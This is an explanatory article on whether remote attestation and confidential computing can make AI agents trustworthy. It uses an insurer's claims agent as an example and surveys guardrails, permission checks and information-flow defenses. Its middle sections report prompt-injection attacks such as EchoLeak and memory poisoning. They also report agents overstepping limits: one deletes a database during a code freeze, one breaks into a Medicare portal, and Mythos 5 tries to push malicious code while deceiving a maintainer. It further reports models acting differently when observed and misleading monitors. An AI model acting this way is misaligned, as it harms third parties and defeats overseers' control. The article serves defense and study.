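| 3 × 4 | 350,215,127,250 | 21,112 | 12 |

The server can add and multiply the encrypted values without knowing the key. But the remainder, which cryptographers call noise, grows with every multiplication. If the server multiplies by the encrypted 3 once more, the noise exceeds the key and the customer decrypts 10 instead of 36. Real schemes are far more secure than this one but have the same problem. They reduce the noise with an operation called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation. A language model needs very many multiplications in a row.

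*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, took 94.5 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens (about a paragraph of a demand letter) on one H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Generating text is slower. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds on a GPU for each output token, so a 200-token reply would take about five and a half hours.

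The insurer would not have to trust the chip maker or the cloud company to keep the data secret. It would still have to trust the server to run the right calculation, because Yu and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol, though it may try to read the data. An agent is harder to run this way because the server cannot read the model's answer to find out which tool to call. The insurer's own computer has to decrypt every answer and make the call itself.

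In *multi-party computation*, several servers each hold a part of the data that is meaningless alone. To hide a bill of $1,200, the insurer could send 8,431 to one server and –7,231 to another. For a second bill of $300, it could send 5,120 and –4,820. Each server adds its two numbers, and the results, 13,551 and –12,051, add up to $1,500. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, so that the size of a number reveals nothing.) The servers can add without communicating, but they have to communicate to multiply, so a language model's many multiplications produce a great deal of network traffic. The insurer also has to trust the servers' owners not to combine their parts. It might trust two companies with different interests, but would not trust two machines at the same cloud company.

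Recent timings for large models are scarce. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference, still cites the 2023 paper on the PUMA system, which has LLaMA-7B "in five minutes" in its title. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of both homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation at two to four orders of magnitude, and they consider this impractical for interactive work with models of this size.

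| Method | What it achieves | Whom the insurer has to trust | Cost on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested machine | Hides the prompt from the operator and identifies the software | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software | 4% to 8% less throughput on an H100 |
| Proof of inference | Shows that a certain model produced the answer | The supplier, to keep the prompt private | About 40 to 95 times the computation |
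| Homomorphic encryption | Hides the prompt and the answer | The server, to run the right calculation | Nearly 100 seconds per token of output for a small model |
| Multi-party computation | Hides the prompt from each server | The servers' owners, not to collude | 100 to 10,000 times |

An attested GPU is therefore the only one of these that could hide the insurer's prompts from the supplier's staff at a tolerable speed today. Proofs of inference could complement it. If the supplier ran an open model in Sable's whole-number version, the insurer could demand a proof for one request in a hundred, chosen at random after the answer had arrived. At 5,000 requests a day, the proofs would cost about $3.20 a day and would soon expose a supplier that regularly substituted a cheaper model. No cryptographic method can keep the contents of the outgoing email from the opposing lawyer, who has to read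 it.

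## What can a correctly attested agent still do wrong?

Suppose all the insurer's checks have succeeded. Every machine has produced a valid report, the connection ends at the right machine, and nobody has broken the chip. A demand letter then arrives with a paragraph addressed to whatever software reads it, asking for the settlement figures in other claimants' cases. The agent might ignore the paragraph, or it might look up the figures and include them in its reply, but its measurement would be 1f6b in both cases.

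### Code identity and behavior

An ordinary claims program would copy the letter into a database field. Unless the program had a bug, nothing in the letter could change which queries it ran next, because a programmer had already fixed them. In an agent, the model chooses the next tool call, and its choice depends on its *context*, which is all the text it is processing at that moment:

`next action = Model(weights, standing instructions, letter, claim file, memory, earlier tool results)`

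Attestation can cover the weights and standing instructions, but the agent's other inputs arrive after launch, and strangers write some of them. Omega hashes the input to each task, which identifies the input but doesn't show whether it contains a planted instruction. Most services also choose each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Forough and colleagues point out that a model can't reliably distinguish a legitimate instruction from a planted one by its form, so the attacker doesn't have to get past a login or steal a key. Signatures don't help much, because the law firm's mail server could correctly sign the letter with the extra paragraph in it.

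According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Raghu Yeluri, Intel's lead security architect for confidential AI, argued at the Confidential Computing Summit on June 23, 2026 that customers now need more than proof of which code ran. His reason was that text an agent reads can make it misbehave even if its code is the approved version. The consortium's summary describes the question now as whether "this agent [is] doing the right thing, and why, right now". This concession carries some weight because Intel sells the hardware. *Agentic AI and Confidential Computing*, an earlier Intel article by Yeluri and Souppaya, calls the pairing "a perfect synergy" in its subtitle.

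### Threats at five layers

Agents need both a trusted execution environment, which protects a program from the rest of the machine, and a *sandbox*, which protects everything else from the program. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of malicious operating-system commands ran successfully on agents that had no sandbox. Putting those agents in a confidential virtual machine would have hidden the commands from the cloud company without stopping them.

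The same survey divides an agent into five layers. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

| Layer | In the insurer's agent | What a trusted execution environment addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reading letters, files and tool results | The operator reading them in memory | Instructions planted in a letter or document |
| Planning | The model's choice of the next step | Theft of the weights, and changes to the approved code | A manipulated goal, or a badly chosen one |
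| Memory | Notes, past conversations and the document store | The operator reading what is in protected memory | False entries that arrive through normal use |
| Action | Database queries and emails | Theft of the agent's passwords, and tampering with its calls | A harmful call that the agent chose itself |
| Coordination | Messages to the billing firm's agent | Impersonation, if both sides attest and sign | An authentic partner that sends misleading information |

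The pattern in the table arises because confidential computing was built mainly to stop the cloud operator, who controls the hypervisor. Forough and colleagues rank four kinds of attacker by strength. The weakest is an outsider who controls no privileged software and can only supply text. Anyone can be in this position, and although such an attacker is much weaker than the cloud operator, confidential computing does the least to stop them.

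Attacks before launch can also get through. If somebody poisoned the model's weights during training, the chip would hash them like any others.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). An attacker only had to send the worker an email with disguised instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then leak the confidential details as soon as it appeared on the screen, without the worker clicking on anything. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email.

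Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that the product was in use, but the attack was a researchers' demonstration. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

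Attestation would not have prevented the leak, because Copilot was running Microsoft's code with the worker's own permissions and disclosed the data in an answer it was allowed to give. Attestation would not have revealed the leak either, because the report would have been the same before and after the malicious email. Copilot had a filter for planted instructions, and a verifier could have confirmed that it was installed, but the email's wording evaded it.

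Microsoft's customers had nothing to install, so they had to take its word that the fix was in place. If Microsoft had published measurements for its releases, customers could have used an attestation report to check that the corrected version was running.

Reddy and Gujral trace the fault to a design that mixed email from strangers with internal documents in one context. The insurer's agent has to do the same, because it can't assess a demand letter without having the claim file in the same prompt.

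### Planted memories

EchoLeak needed the malicious email to be in the context when the worker asked a question. An agent with long-term memory can be misled for much longer, because it saves notes during one task and loads them into its context in later ones. A false note can therefore affect decisions weeks after the document that caused it is gone. Yeluri warned at the summit that attackers will plant dormant manipulations in long-term memory that gradually change an agent's objectives.

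Microsoft (2026) documented a commercial version in February. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request that also contained hidden instructions, such as to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they do not show how many assistants saved the instructions. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* adds that instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages can also alter an assistant's memory.

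The companies in Microsoft's sample wanted favorable recommendations. In the insurer's case, a clinic's invoice might contain a sentence that leads the agent to record that the clinic's bills need no further checking. The agent would then approve inflated bills for months, and an employee checking any one of those later invoices would find nothing suspicious.

A measurement taken at launch wouldn't detect the false note, because the agent's memory, like the document store, changes every day. Attestation does help against a cloud administrator, who cannot edit the notes directly if the agent's measured software encrypts them and checks their integrity. But the clinic's note gets in through the agent's approved software, which would encrypt and protect it along with the genuine ones.

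A tamper-evident log could at least help with the cleanup. If the log recorded which document led to each note, the insurer could find the clinic's invoice, delete the note and review the bills that the agent had approved since, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

Hugo Romero of AMD opened a talk at the same summit with the case of an agent that was working in a live system and deleted a commercial database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The consortium's recap gives few details and doesn't mention an attacker, so we can't tell from it what the agent was responding to. But the agent plainly had the technical ability to delete the database.

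The underlying weakness, as Forough and colleagues describe it, is that an ordinary program's credentials list the operations it may perform, while much of an agent's authority is set out in plain-language statements such as "we are in a code freeze". The database never receives those statements, only a delete command from an account that is allowed to delete.

A valid attestation would have made no difference here. If the database had required a fresh report before accepting the command, the agent's machine could have supplied one. An account without permission to delete would have stopped the command, whatever the agent had concluded about the freeze. The insurer can restrict its own agent's account in the same way. That agent needs to read one claim file at a time and write a summary to it, but it doesn't need to read every file or delete any.

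Attestation helps more against agents that nobody approved. Monique Dumais, chief information officer of the investment company Capital Group, told the summit that she worries most about agents built by business staff. She cannot see whether a non-technical employee has put a password into a prompt or connected an agent to a forbidden data source. If the company's databases accepted connections only from machines with approved measurements, an agent built on an ordinary laptop could not connect.

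The consortium overstates the match when it writes in its recap that her requests "mapped exactly" onto what confidential computing promises. Many employees build agents on a platform their company has already approved, by writing a prompt and choosing data sources from a menu. These agents all run the same platform code, so unless the measurement also covers the prompt and the connections, the databases can't distinguish a careful employee's agent from a careless one's. Even then, somebody has to read each prompt before approving its hash.

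### The Medicare portal and the July test

In the remaining cases, no outsider planted any instructions. Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a separate site for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

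OpenAI recorded the incident internally by August 12 and emailed the Australian agency on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

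The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a difficult hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

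Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had explicitly forbidden it either. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain the conduct, which also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

Valid attestation would not have prevented either incident. It could have confirmed that the intended model was running with the intended instructions, but both agents took their unauthorized actions while pursuing their given tasks. If the safety filters are part of the measured software, a report could also show an outside party that they are missing. But OpenAI and AISI already knew how they had configured their systems, and the Medicare portal's operators had no reason to require a report from visitors.

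A follow-up investigation shows that knowing which model is running tells you little about how it will behave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to know why the model had acted as it did, because companies increasingly let models work on long tasks unsupervised. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the worst run at the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents periodically summarize their work to save space, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

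| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with about 4 pieces of added evidence | When asked, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task |
| Mythos 5, with 16 pieces of added evidence | It continued the attack in every run |
| The same, plus a section telling it not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Six often attacked even though, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people |
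| Runs in which a model attacked | Its written reasoning considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of them, depending on the model |

Mythos 5 had the same weights when it answered the question as when it carried out the attack, so a hash of them could not have distinguished the two. Behavior also varied across the 25 runs, although the model and the explicit prohibition were the same in each.

This also makes it harder for an auditor to certify that a model respects limits, as property attestation would require. An auditor who relied on the model's answers would have passed Mythos 5. Watching the model work is a better test, but models may behave differently when observed. Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that did not attack, more often noted in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain its better result.

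These figures don't measure how likely the insurer's own agent is to misbehave. The tests used a hacking exercise with the cyber filters off, and neither incident involved a product in a form the insurer could have bought. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company disables those filters for such testing but deploys them with its generally available models. A claims agent has less reason to attack anyone, but it also works toward a goal, and an obstacle such as a missing document could lead it to try something its owners never thought to forbid.

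### When isolation hides the agent

Investigators discovered both incidents through monitoring and stored records. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and then found the rest in the agent's transcript. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs.

A trusted execution environment can make both kinds of discovery harder. Many companies monitor their servers with security tools that run on the host and inspect activity inside virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine blocks these tools just as it blocks a dishonest administrator. The host can still see that traffic is leaving and where it is going, so AISI's first alarm would probably have worked. But if the software inside exported no logs, the staff would have had no transcript to read. A service that kept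 no data could not have searched its old runs as OpenAI did.

A company may not see what an agent does, even when the agent runs without special hardware. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak, in which a malicious email could lead ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web, to send private details from the inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the leak might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. OpenAI fixed the fault that August, and there was no known campaign against real victims. If such an agent also ran in isolated memory without logs, OpenAI's staff would have trouble seeing the leak too.

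The insurer can avoid this by designing the logging before launch. Software inside the protected machine can record each tool call and encrypt the records with a public key, while only the insurer's security team holds the matching private key. This prevents the cloud company from reading the log. The logging program is part of the measurement, so the insurer can check that it was there at launch. The program needs to run separately from the agent, with permissions the agent doesn't have. Otherwise a misbehaving agent could switch off the log.

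The log creates a new privacy problem, because full transcripts of the agent's work would contain every claimant's medical history. The insurer could limit the routine log to tool names, destinations and the amount of data sent, and keep the full text for a short period under stricter access. The routine log would have been enough to show that an agent was contacting a government portal. It might miss a confidential figure in an otherwise normal email to a lawyer, which only someone who read the email could catch.

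Monitoring can fail even when it has the full text. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks beforehand with bad arguments that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor. They cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably not have flagged an earlier incident, because the model's explanation made the conduct seem acceptable. Reviewers therefore have to compare an agent's actions with what it was allowed to do, rather than rely on its explanation.

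Someone also has to be able to intervene when a correctly attested agent does something wrong. Sardar and colleagues argue that evidence of an agent's technical state "should not be equated with governability", which also depends on whether its permissions still fit the task, who is responsible for its actions, and whether anyone can still intervene. The cloud company can shut down a confidential virtual machine without being able to read it, but the insurer has to know when to ask for a shutdown. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alarm, three days after the unsanctioned actions had begun. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach.

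## Can attestation prove that limits on an agent were enforced?

A customer can learn little about an agent's behavior from its measurement, but a program that restrains the agent can be much more predictable. Suppose the insurer's agent can send email only through a gateway that compares every recipient with a list. The gateway contains no language model, so nothing in a demand letter can change how it compares recipients, and anyone who has read its code knows what it will do with a given message. If the insurer attests the gateway instead of the agent, a matching measurement is good evidence that the limit was in force.

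The gateway is a simple guardrail, a program that checks or blocks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Other guardrails are language models that judge whether a text is harmful, and measuring one of these gives weaker evidence that limits were enforced.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who offers an agent online and advertises a guardrail, but skips it, misconfigures it or runs an altered version. Users can't inspect the agent, because developers treat their prompts and other settings as trade secrets. The insurer is in this position with the billing firm's agent. The proposed proof works like this:

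1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which passes the agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls through the guardrail.
2. The wrapper starts in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware measures it. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. For each response, the wrapper requests an attestation report that contains its measurement and `Hash(input, response)`.
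4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, and hashes the conversation to see whether it matches.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the protected environment. For guardrails, they tried Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. To simulate cheating, they altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's check detected every change.

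| | With proof | Ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Generating the response in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Generating the response in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing the attestation report | 98 ms | – | – |
| Checking the report | 5 ms | – | – |
| Server cost per hour | $0.192 | $0.0104 | 18.5 times |

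The cost ratio makes the extra expense look larger than it is, because the ordinary server is one of Amazon's smallest. The difference is about $130 a month, which the insurer would hardly notice.

The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. Of the messages that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, 59% really were (its precision), and it flagged only 54% of all the unsafe messages (its recall). The usual combined score is

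`F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56`

So nearly half of the unsafe messages would have passed with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked them. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful answers on a private copy until one gets through. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice and still presents a genuine proof. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest loading only prompts there, not executable code.

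In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet, so the report showed that the wrapper had made the call, but not which model had answered. The design also lets the developer read the inputs and responses. The insurer could use it to check that the billing firm's guardrail had run, but the billing firm could still read the medical bills.

### Permission checks on tool calls

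A deterministic limit produces the same result whenever it receives the same call, without having to interpret text. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes such a limit at the operating-system level, using seL4, a small kernel with a computer-checked proof of correctness. The agent runs in an isolated compartment and can call a function only through a channel that the kernel permits. If a planted instruction leads the agent to attempt a deletion, the attempt fails when its compartment has no channel for deleting.

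Researchers often test such limits on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in the text the agents read. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites the results for Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. In ordinary use, Progent slightly reduced the share of completed tasks, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with Progent than without it.

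A cruder limit can reduce task completion much more. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a filter that withholds any tool a task does not appear to need. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, against 86.6% with no defense. A supplier that advertises a zero attack success rate should therefore also publish the agent's task completion rate.

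These checks normally run inside one company's system. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, a paper from February, add signatures so that they can work between systems. They put an enforcement point at each of four boundaries, where the agent receives prompts, calls tools, takes in outside data, or saves context for later. A caller has to send

`call = arguments, policy, Sign(key, arguments || policy)`

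The enforcement point verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and checks the call against the rules. Rules from the company, department and team combine so that each layer can only narrow the permissions it inherits. One sample rule blocks any customer database query containing DELETE or DROP. Such a rule might have saved the database that an agent deleted during a code freeze.

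A policy can also enforce the order of steps. In another example, an agent may write a report only if a signed record shows that the analysis is finished, and may email the report only if a similar record shows that the report is finished. Rajagopalan and Rao call these records attestations, but they don't involve measurements by a chip.

Their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases with no false alarms, and a check took less than a millisecond unless it called a language model. The cases are variations on 11 attack patterns, and the team chose both the patterns and the policies. The result is good evidence that the enforcement code works, but not that another company's policy would cover the attacks that company faces. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the system.

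Rajagopalan and Rao write that breaking the system "requires breaking cryptography, not crafting clever prompts". That is true only of actions that the policy forbids. If a letter leads the insurer's agent to record an inflated settlement, the agent makes a correctly signed call to a tool it is allowed to use. The customer has to supply the policy, and the scheme treats a missing policy as adding no restrictions.

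The security proof assumes that the enforcement points run correctly and that nobody can bypass them. Each is by default a library inside the application it guards, so malicious code that takes over the application might interfere with it. Remote attestation can support this assumption. The insurer could run the enforcement point as a separate program in its own protected environment, and the claims database could require a valid attestation report from that program before accepting its calls.

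### Labels that follow the data

A permission check can establish that the agent may send email, but not where the contents of a particular email came from. *Information-flow control*, which dates from military computing in the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data and combines the labels whenever the data mix. In the insurer's case, the label could list the claims whose files the agent has read. The gateway would then apply one rule to every recipient:

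`allow if claims(email) ⊆ claims(recipient)`

In words, the recipient must have permission to see every claim in the label. Suppose that a lawyer may see only claim 17, and that the lawyer's letter contains a planted paragraph asking about claim 23:

| Step | Claims in the label |
|---|---|
| Read the letter | 17 |
| Look up claim 17 | 17 |
| Look up claim 23 | 17, 23 |
| Reply to the lawyer | Blocked, because the lawyer may not see 23 |

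The gateway can block the reply without recognizing the paragraph as an attack. But it would block the reply even if the agent had ignored everything in claim 23, because the label records what the agent read, not what it used. This also disrupts ordinary work. If the agent compares the injury with 30 past settlements, the label lists 31 claims, and the gateway blocks every legitimate reply.

This is called *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it by simulating thousands of tasks across different arrangements of agents, without running any language models. Sensitive labels spread less when agents could communicate directly and when only a few agents held the sensitive tools. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number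 of agents. No arrangement prevented label creep, partly because nothing in the simulation could lower a label. The result still supports the team's conclusion that real systems need *declassification*, a controlled way to remove labels.

A system can avoid some label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and dropping the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) tested this approach on AgentDojo. It removed more label creep than any of the seven methods it was compared with, and its integrity policy blocked every attack call. It kept the labels of almost all the inputs behind attacks, but not all, so a system that relies on it is no longer fully deterministic.

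FLOWSEAL, presented by Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, is a current design for confidentiality. It labels data using ownership records, such as a document's access list, so the agent does not have to work out what is sensitive. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share data. This code always allows trusted recipients and always blocks those on a blacklist. For anyone else, a separate language model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED.

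| Test of FLOWSEAL | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitive items leaked, across eight kinds of attack | 0% to 3.3% |
| One attack that presents a request as routine shared work | 0.5% leaked, down from 52.2% |
| An attack on an agent using real Gmail and Notion accounts | None leaked, against 34.7% with a defense based on prompts |
| Harmless tasks completed | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best other defense |

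Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can reach an unauthorized recipient only if the separate model wrongly returns SAFE. Attestation could show that the interceptor ran and queried the model, but a wrong result would still release the data. The design also excludes prompt injection from its threat model and leaves it to other tools.

*Integrity labels* address prompt injection by marking data as trusted or untrusted and keeping untrusted data away from sensitive actions. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) have the model write a complete plan before it reads any outside text. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, and an ordinary program carries out the plan but cannot add or reorder steps. None of the 949 attack runs on AgentDojo succeeded.

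When Girrens and Wang turned on the label checks, the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the checks rejected about 53% of all runs. The labels added very little security on this benchmark, because planning in advance had already limited attackers to four successes in the 949 runs. Other designs reduce task completion less. CaMeL, which also keeps outside text away from the planner and records where each value came from, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% with no defense, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*.

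SPA's checks mostly rejected plans that passed untrusted text to a sensitive tool. The insurer's agent would have this problem if it copied a reply address from the letter. Taking the address from the insurer's own records would avoid it, because no stranger wrote them.

### Microsoft's one-way gate

Microsoft has proposed enforcing limits on outgoing data in the cloud platform. A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction, and some power plants use one to send readings out without letting commands in. Microsoft's "virtual data diode" would instead let data into a protected service and let the customer control what may leave. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich presented it at the June 2026 summit as a way to stop a cloud company from taking the data out, even if the company had been hacked or compelled by a government.

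The slides *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) show a customer checking the service's virtual machine, the hypervisor beneath it, and the network policy that the gate enforces. Checking the policy would close a gap in ordinary attestation, since a virtual machine's report normally doesn't cover the network rules around it. But the slides place the gate in "Confidential Tenancy", the last of four stages toward stronger protection, and give no test results.

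A fully closed gate would suit a service that only stores data, but the insurer's agent has to send a prompt to the AI supplier and an email to a lawyer for every letter, so its policy needs openings for both. The gate could block all other destinations, but a planted instruction could still lead the agent to put another claimant's diagnosis in a permitted email. The insurer would also need labels or a check on the contents to catch that.

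### AEGIS: comparing actions with the job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that also checks what an agent does while it works. It is for shared research computers, where a hijacked agent still has its user's valid passwords and can hide stolen data in ordinary encrypted requests to its model.

Before a job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of what the job may do, covering files, network addresses, tools, running time, memory and the sharing of data with other agents. A person can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS then ties the signed profile to the job's number so an attacker can't substitute a looser one. While the job runs, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records the files the agent opens, the amount it reads and writes, the connections it makes and the programs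 it starts. Once a second, the monitor's software signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the records with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a shared file and another soon reads it, AEGIS treats this as a possible hidden channel, even if each agent's actions look harmless on their own.

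| Test of AEGIS | Result |
|---|---|
| Four kinds of attack, three live trials each | Detected every time |
| Median time to detection | About 500 ms |
| Median data sent before detection | 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack |
| Same attacks against a network leak filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox | Each detected two of four |
| Same attacks against analysis of each agent's behavior separately | None detected |
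| 42 legitimate actions in six workflows | No false alarms |

The half-second delay is mostly a result of the test design, because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. AEGIS therefore limits a leak but doesn't prevent it, and 519 bytes can hold a claimant's name, Social Security number and diagnosis.

The error rates come from a small sample. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate actions, a run of 42 without a false alarm would happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that performed a thousand actions a day would cause 70 false alarms. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS fell short of its perfect detection rate, missing one of the four attacks when it did not also search for known phrases used in prompt injection. That search is off by default. A minimal version that only checked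 file paths missed all four.

Li and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They concede that AEGIS does not count an action as a violation if the profile should forbid it but doesn't, and they recommend that people review the profiles for sensitive work. They also assume that the kernel and the monitoring software are trustworthy. That software, rather than a chip, signs each bundle, so someone who controlled the kernel could sign false records. Remote attestation could at least show that the approved kernel and monitoring software were loaded at launch.

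For the insurer, a profile could limit the agent to one claim's folder, the AI supplier and the email gateway. An alarm would then go off if the agent looked up another claimant's file, but not if it sent an unfair offer to the right lawyer.

### A rule about email and a rule about fairness

Suppose the insurer sets two rules for its agent. The agent must not email claim files to unlisted addresses, and it must settle claims fairly.

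A program can enforce the email rule exactly, because both "claim file" and "listed address" can be entries in a database. The insurer could set this up so that an outside auditor can check it:

1. The gateway runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and the agent's machine has no other route to the email provider.
2. The insurer's key-management system gives the gateway a signing key only after its attestation report passes. The email provider rejects any message from the insurer's agent without a signature from that key.
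3. The gateway checks every recipient, including hidden copies, against the addresses listed for each claim in the label.
4. For each attempt, it signs a numbered record of the decision, with `Hash(email)` and `Hash(address list)`.

The auditor can then check the gateway's measurement against reviewed code, and the signed records against the email provider's delivery log. A message in the delivery log without a matching signed record would show that something bypassed the gateway.

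Each hash of the address list identifies the version in use but doesn't show that the addresses are right. If a letter falsely announced a new address for the law firm, an agent with permission to edit the list could add that address and send files to it without breaking the rule. Only an employee who has confirmed the change with the firm should be able to make it. The rule also covers only email, so a claim file could still reach the AI supplier in a prompt or the monitoring company in a log. Each of those routes needs its own rule.

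Many written policies contain rules that are about as exact. *ActPlane* (2026) collected 607 that an operating system could enforce, and a coding agent turned all of them into working rules in 34 minutes. About two thirds of the resulting clauses notify someone without blocking anything. *LEANGUARD* (2026) formalized customer-service policies for a shop, an airline and a telecom company as 45 rules for 43 tools. It covered only the parts of each policy that a check on a tool call can enforce, and people reviewed and corrected the rules.

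That review is necessary because a rule can run without error and still mean something different from the original sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that nobody can directly check whether a formal rule and a plain-language policy always agree, since the plain language is ambiguous. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a missing exception produces a wrong decision even if the software applies its rules perfectly. Attestation would not detect these errors, because it would identify the rule just as reliably if the rule were badly written.

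"Settle fairly" has no exact version for a program to check. Two experienced adjusters could disagree about the same injury, and the answer depends on facts that may be missing from the file. The insurer can only enforce narrower rules that cover part of what it means:

| Rule | Can a program check it exactly? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No claim file goes by email to an unlisted address | Yes | Whether the list is right |
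| No offer exceeds the amount demanded | Yes, once an employee has entered that amount | Offers that are too low |
| An adjuster approves every offer above $25,000 | Yes, by requiring the adjuster's signature | Whether the adjuster read the file |
| The agent settles fairly | No | – |

The second rule would have stopped the agent from turning a $48,000 demand into a $480,000 settlement, but it would not stop the agent from offering the same claimant $5,000.

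The insurer could also use a second language model to check whether each offer is fair. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, supports such checks. It tests the order and contents of tool calls exactly, and uses a language model to evaluate conditions that depend on meaning. A proof like the one Jin and colleagues built could then show that the second model had reviewed the offer. But that model might make the same mistakes as the first, and it would have to read the same letter, including any planted instructions. The insurer would still need adjusters to review a sample of settlements, including low offers that broke none of its rules.

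## Should companies demand cryptographic guarantees before they deploy agents?

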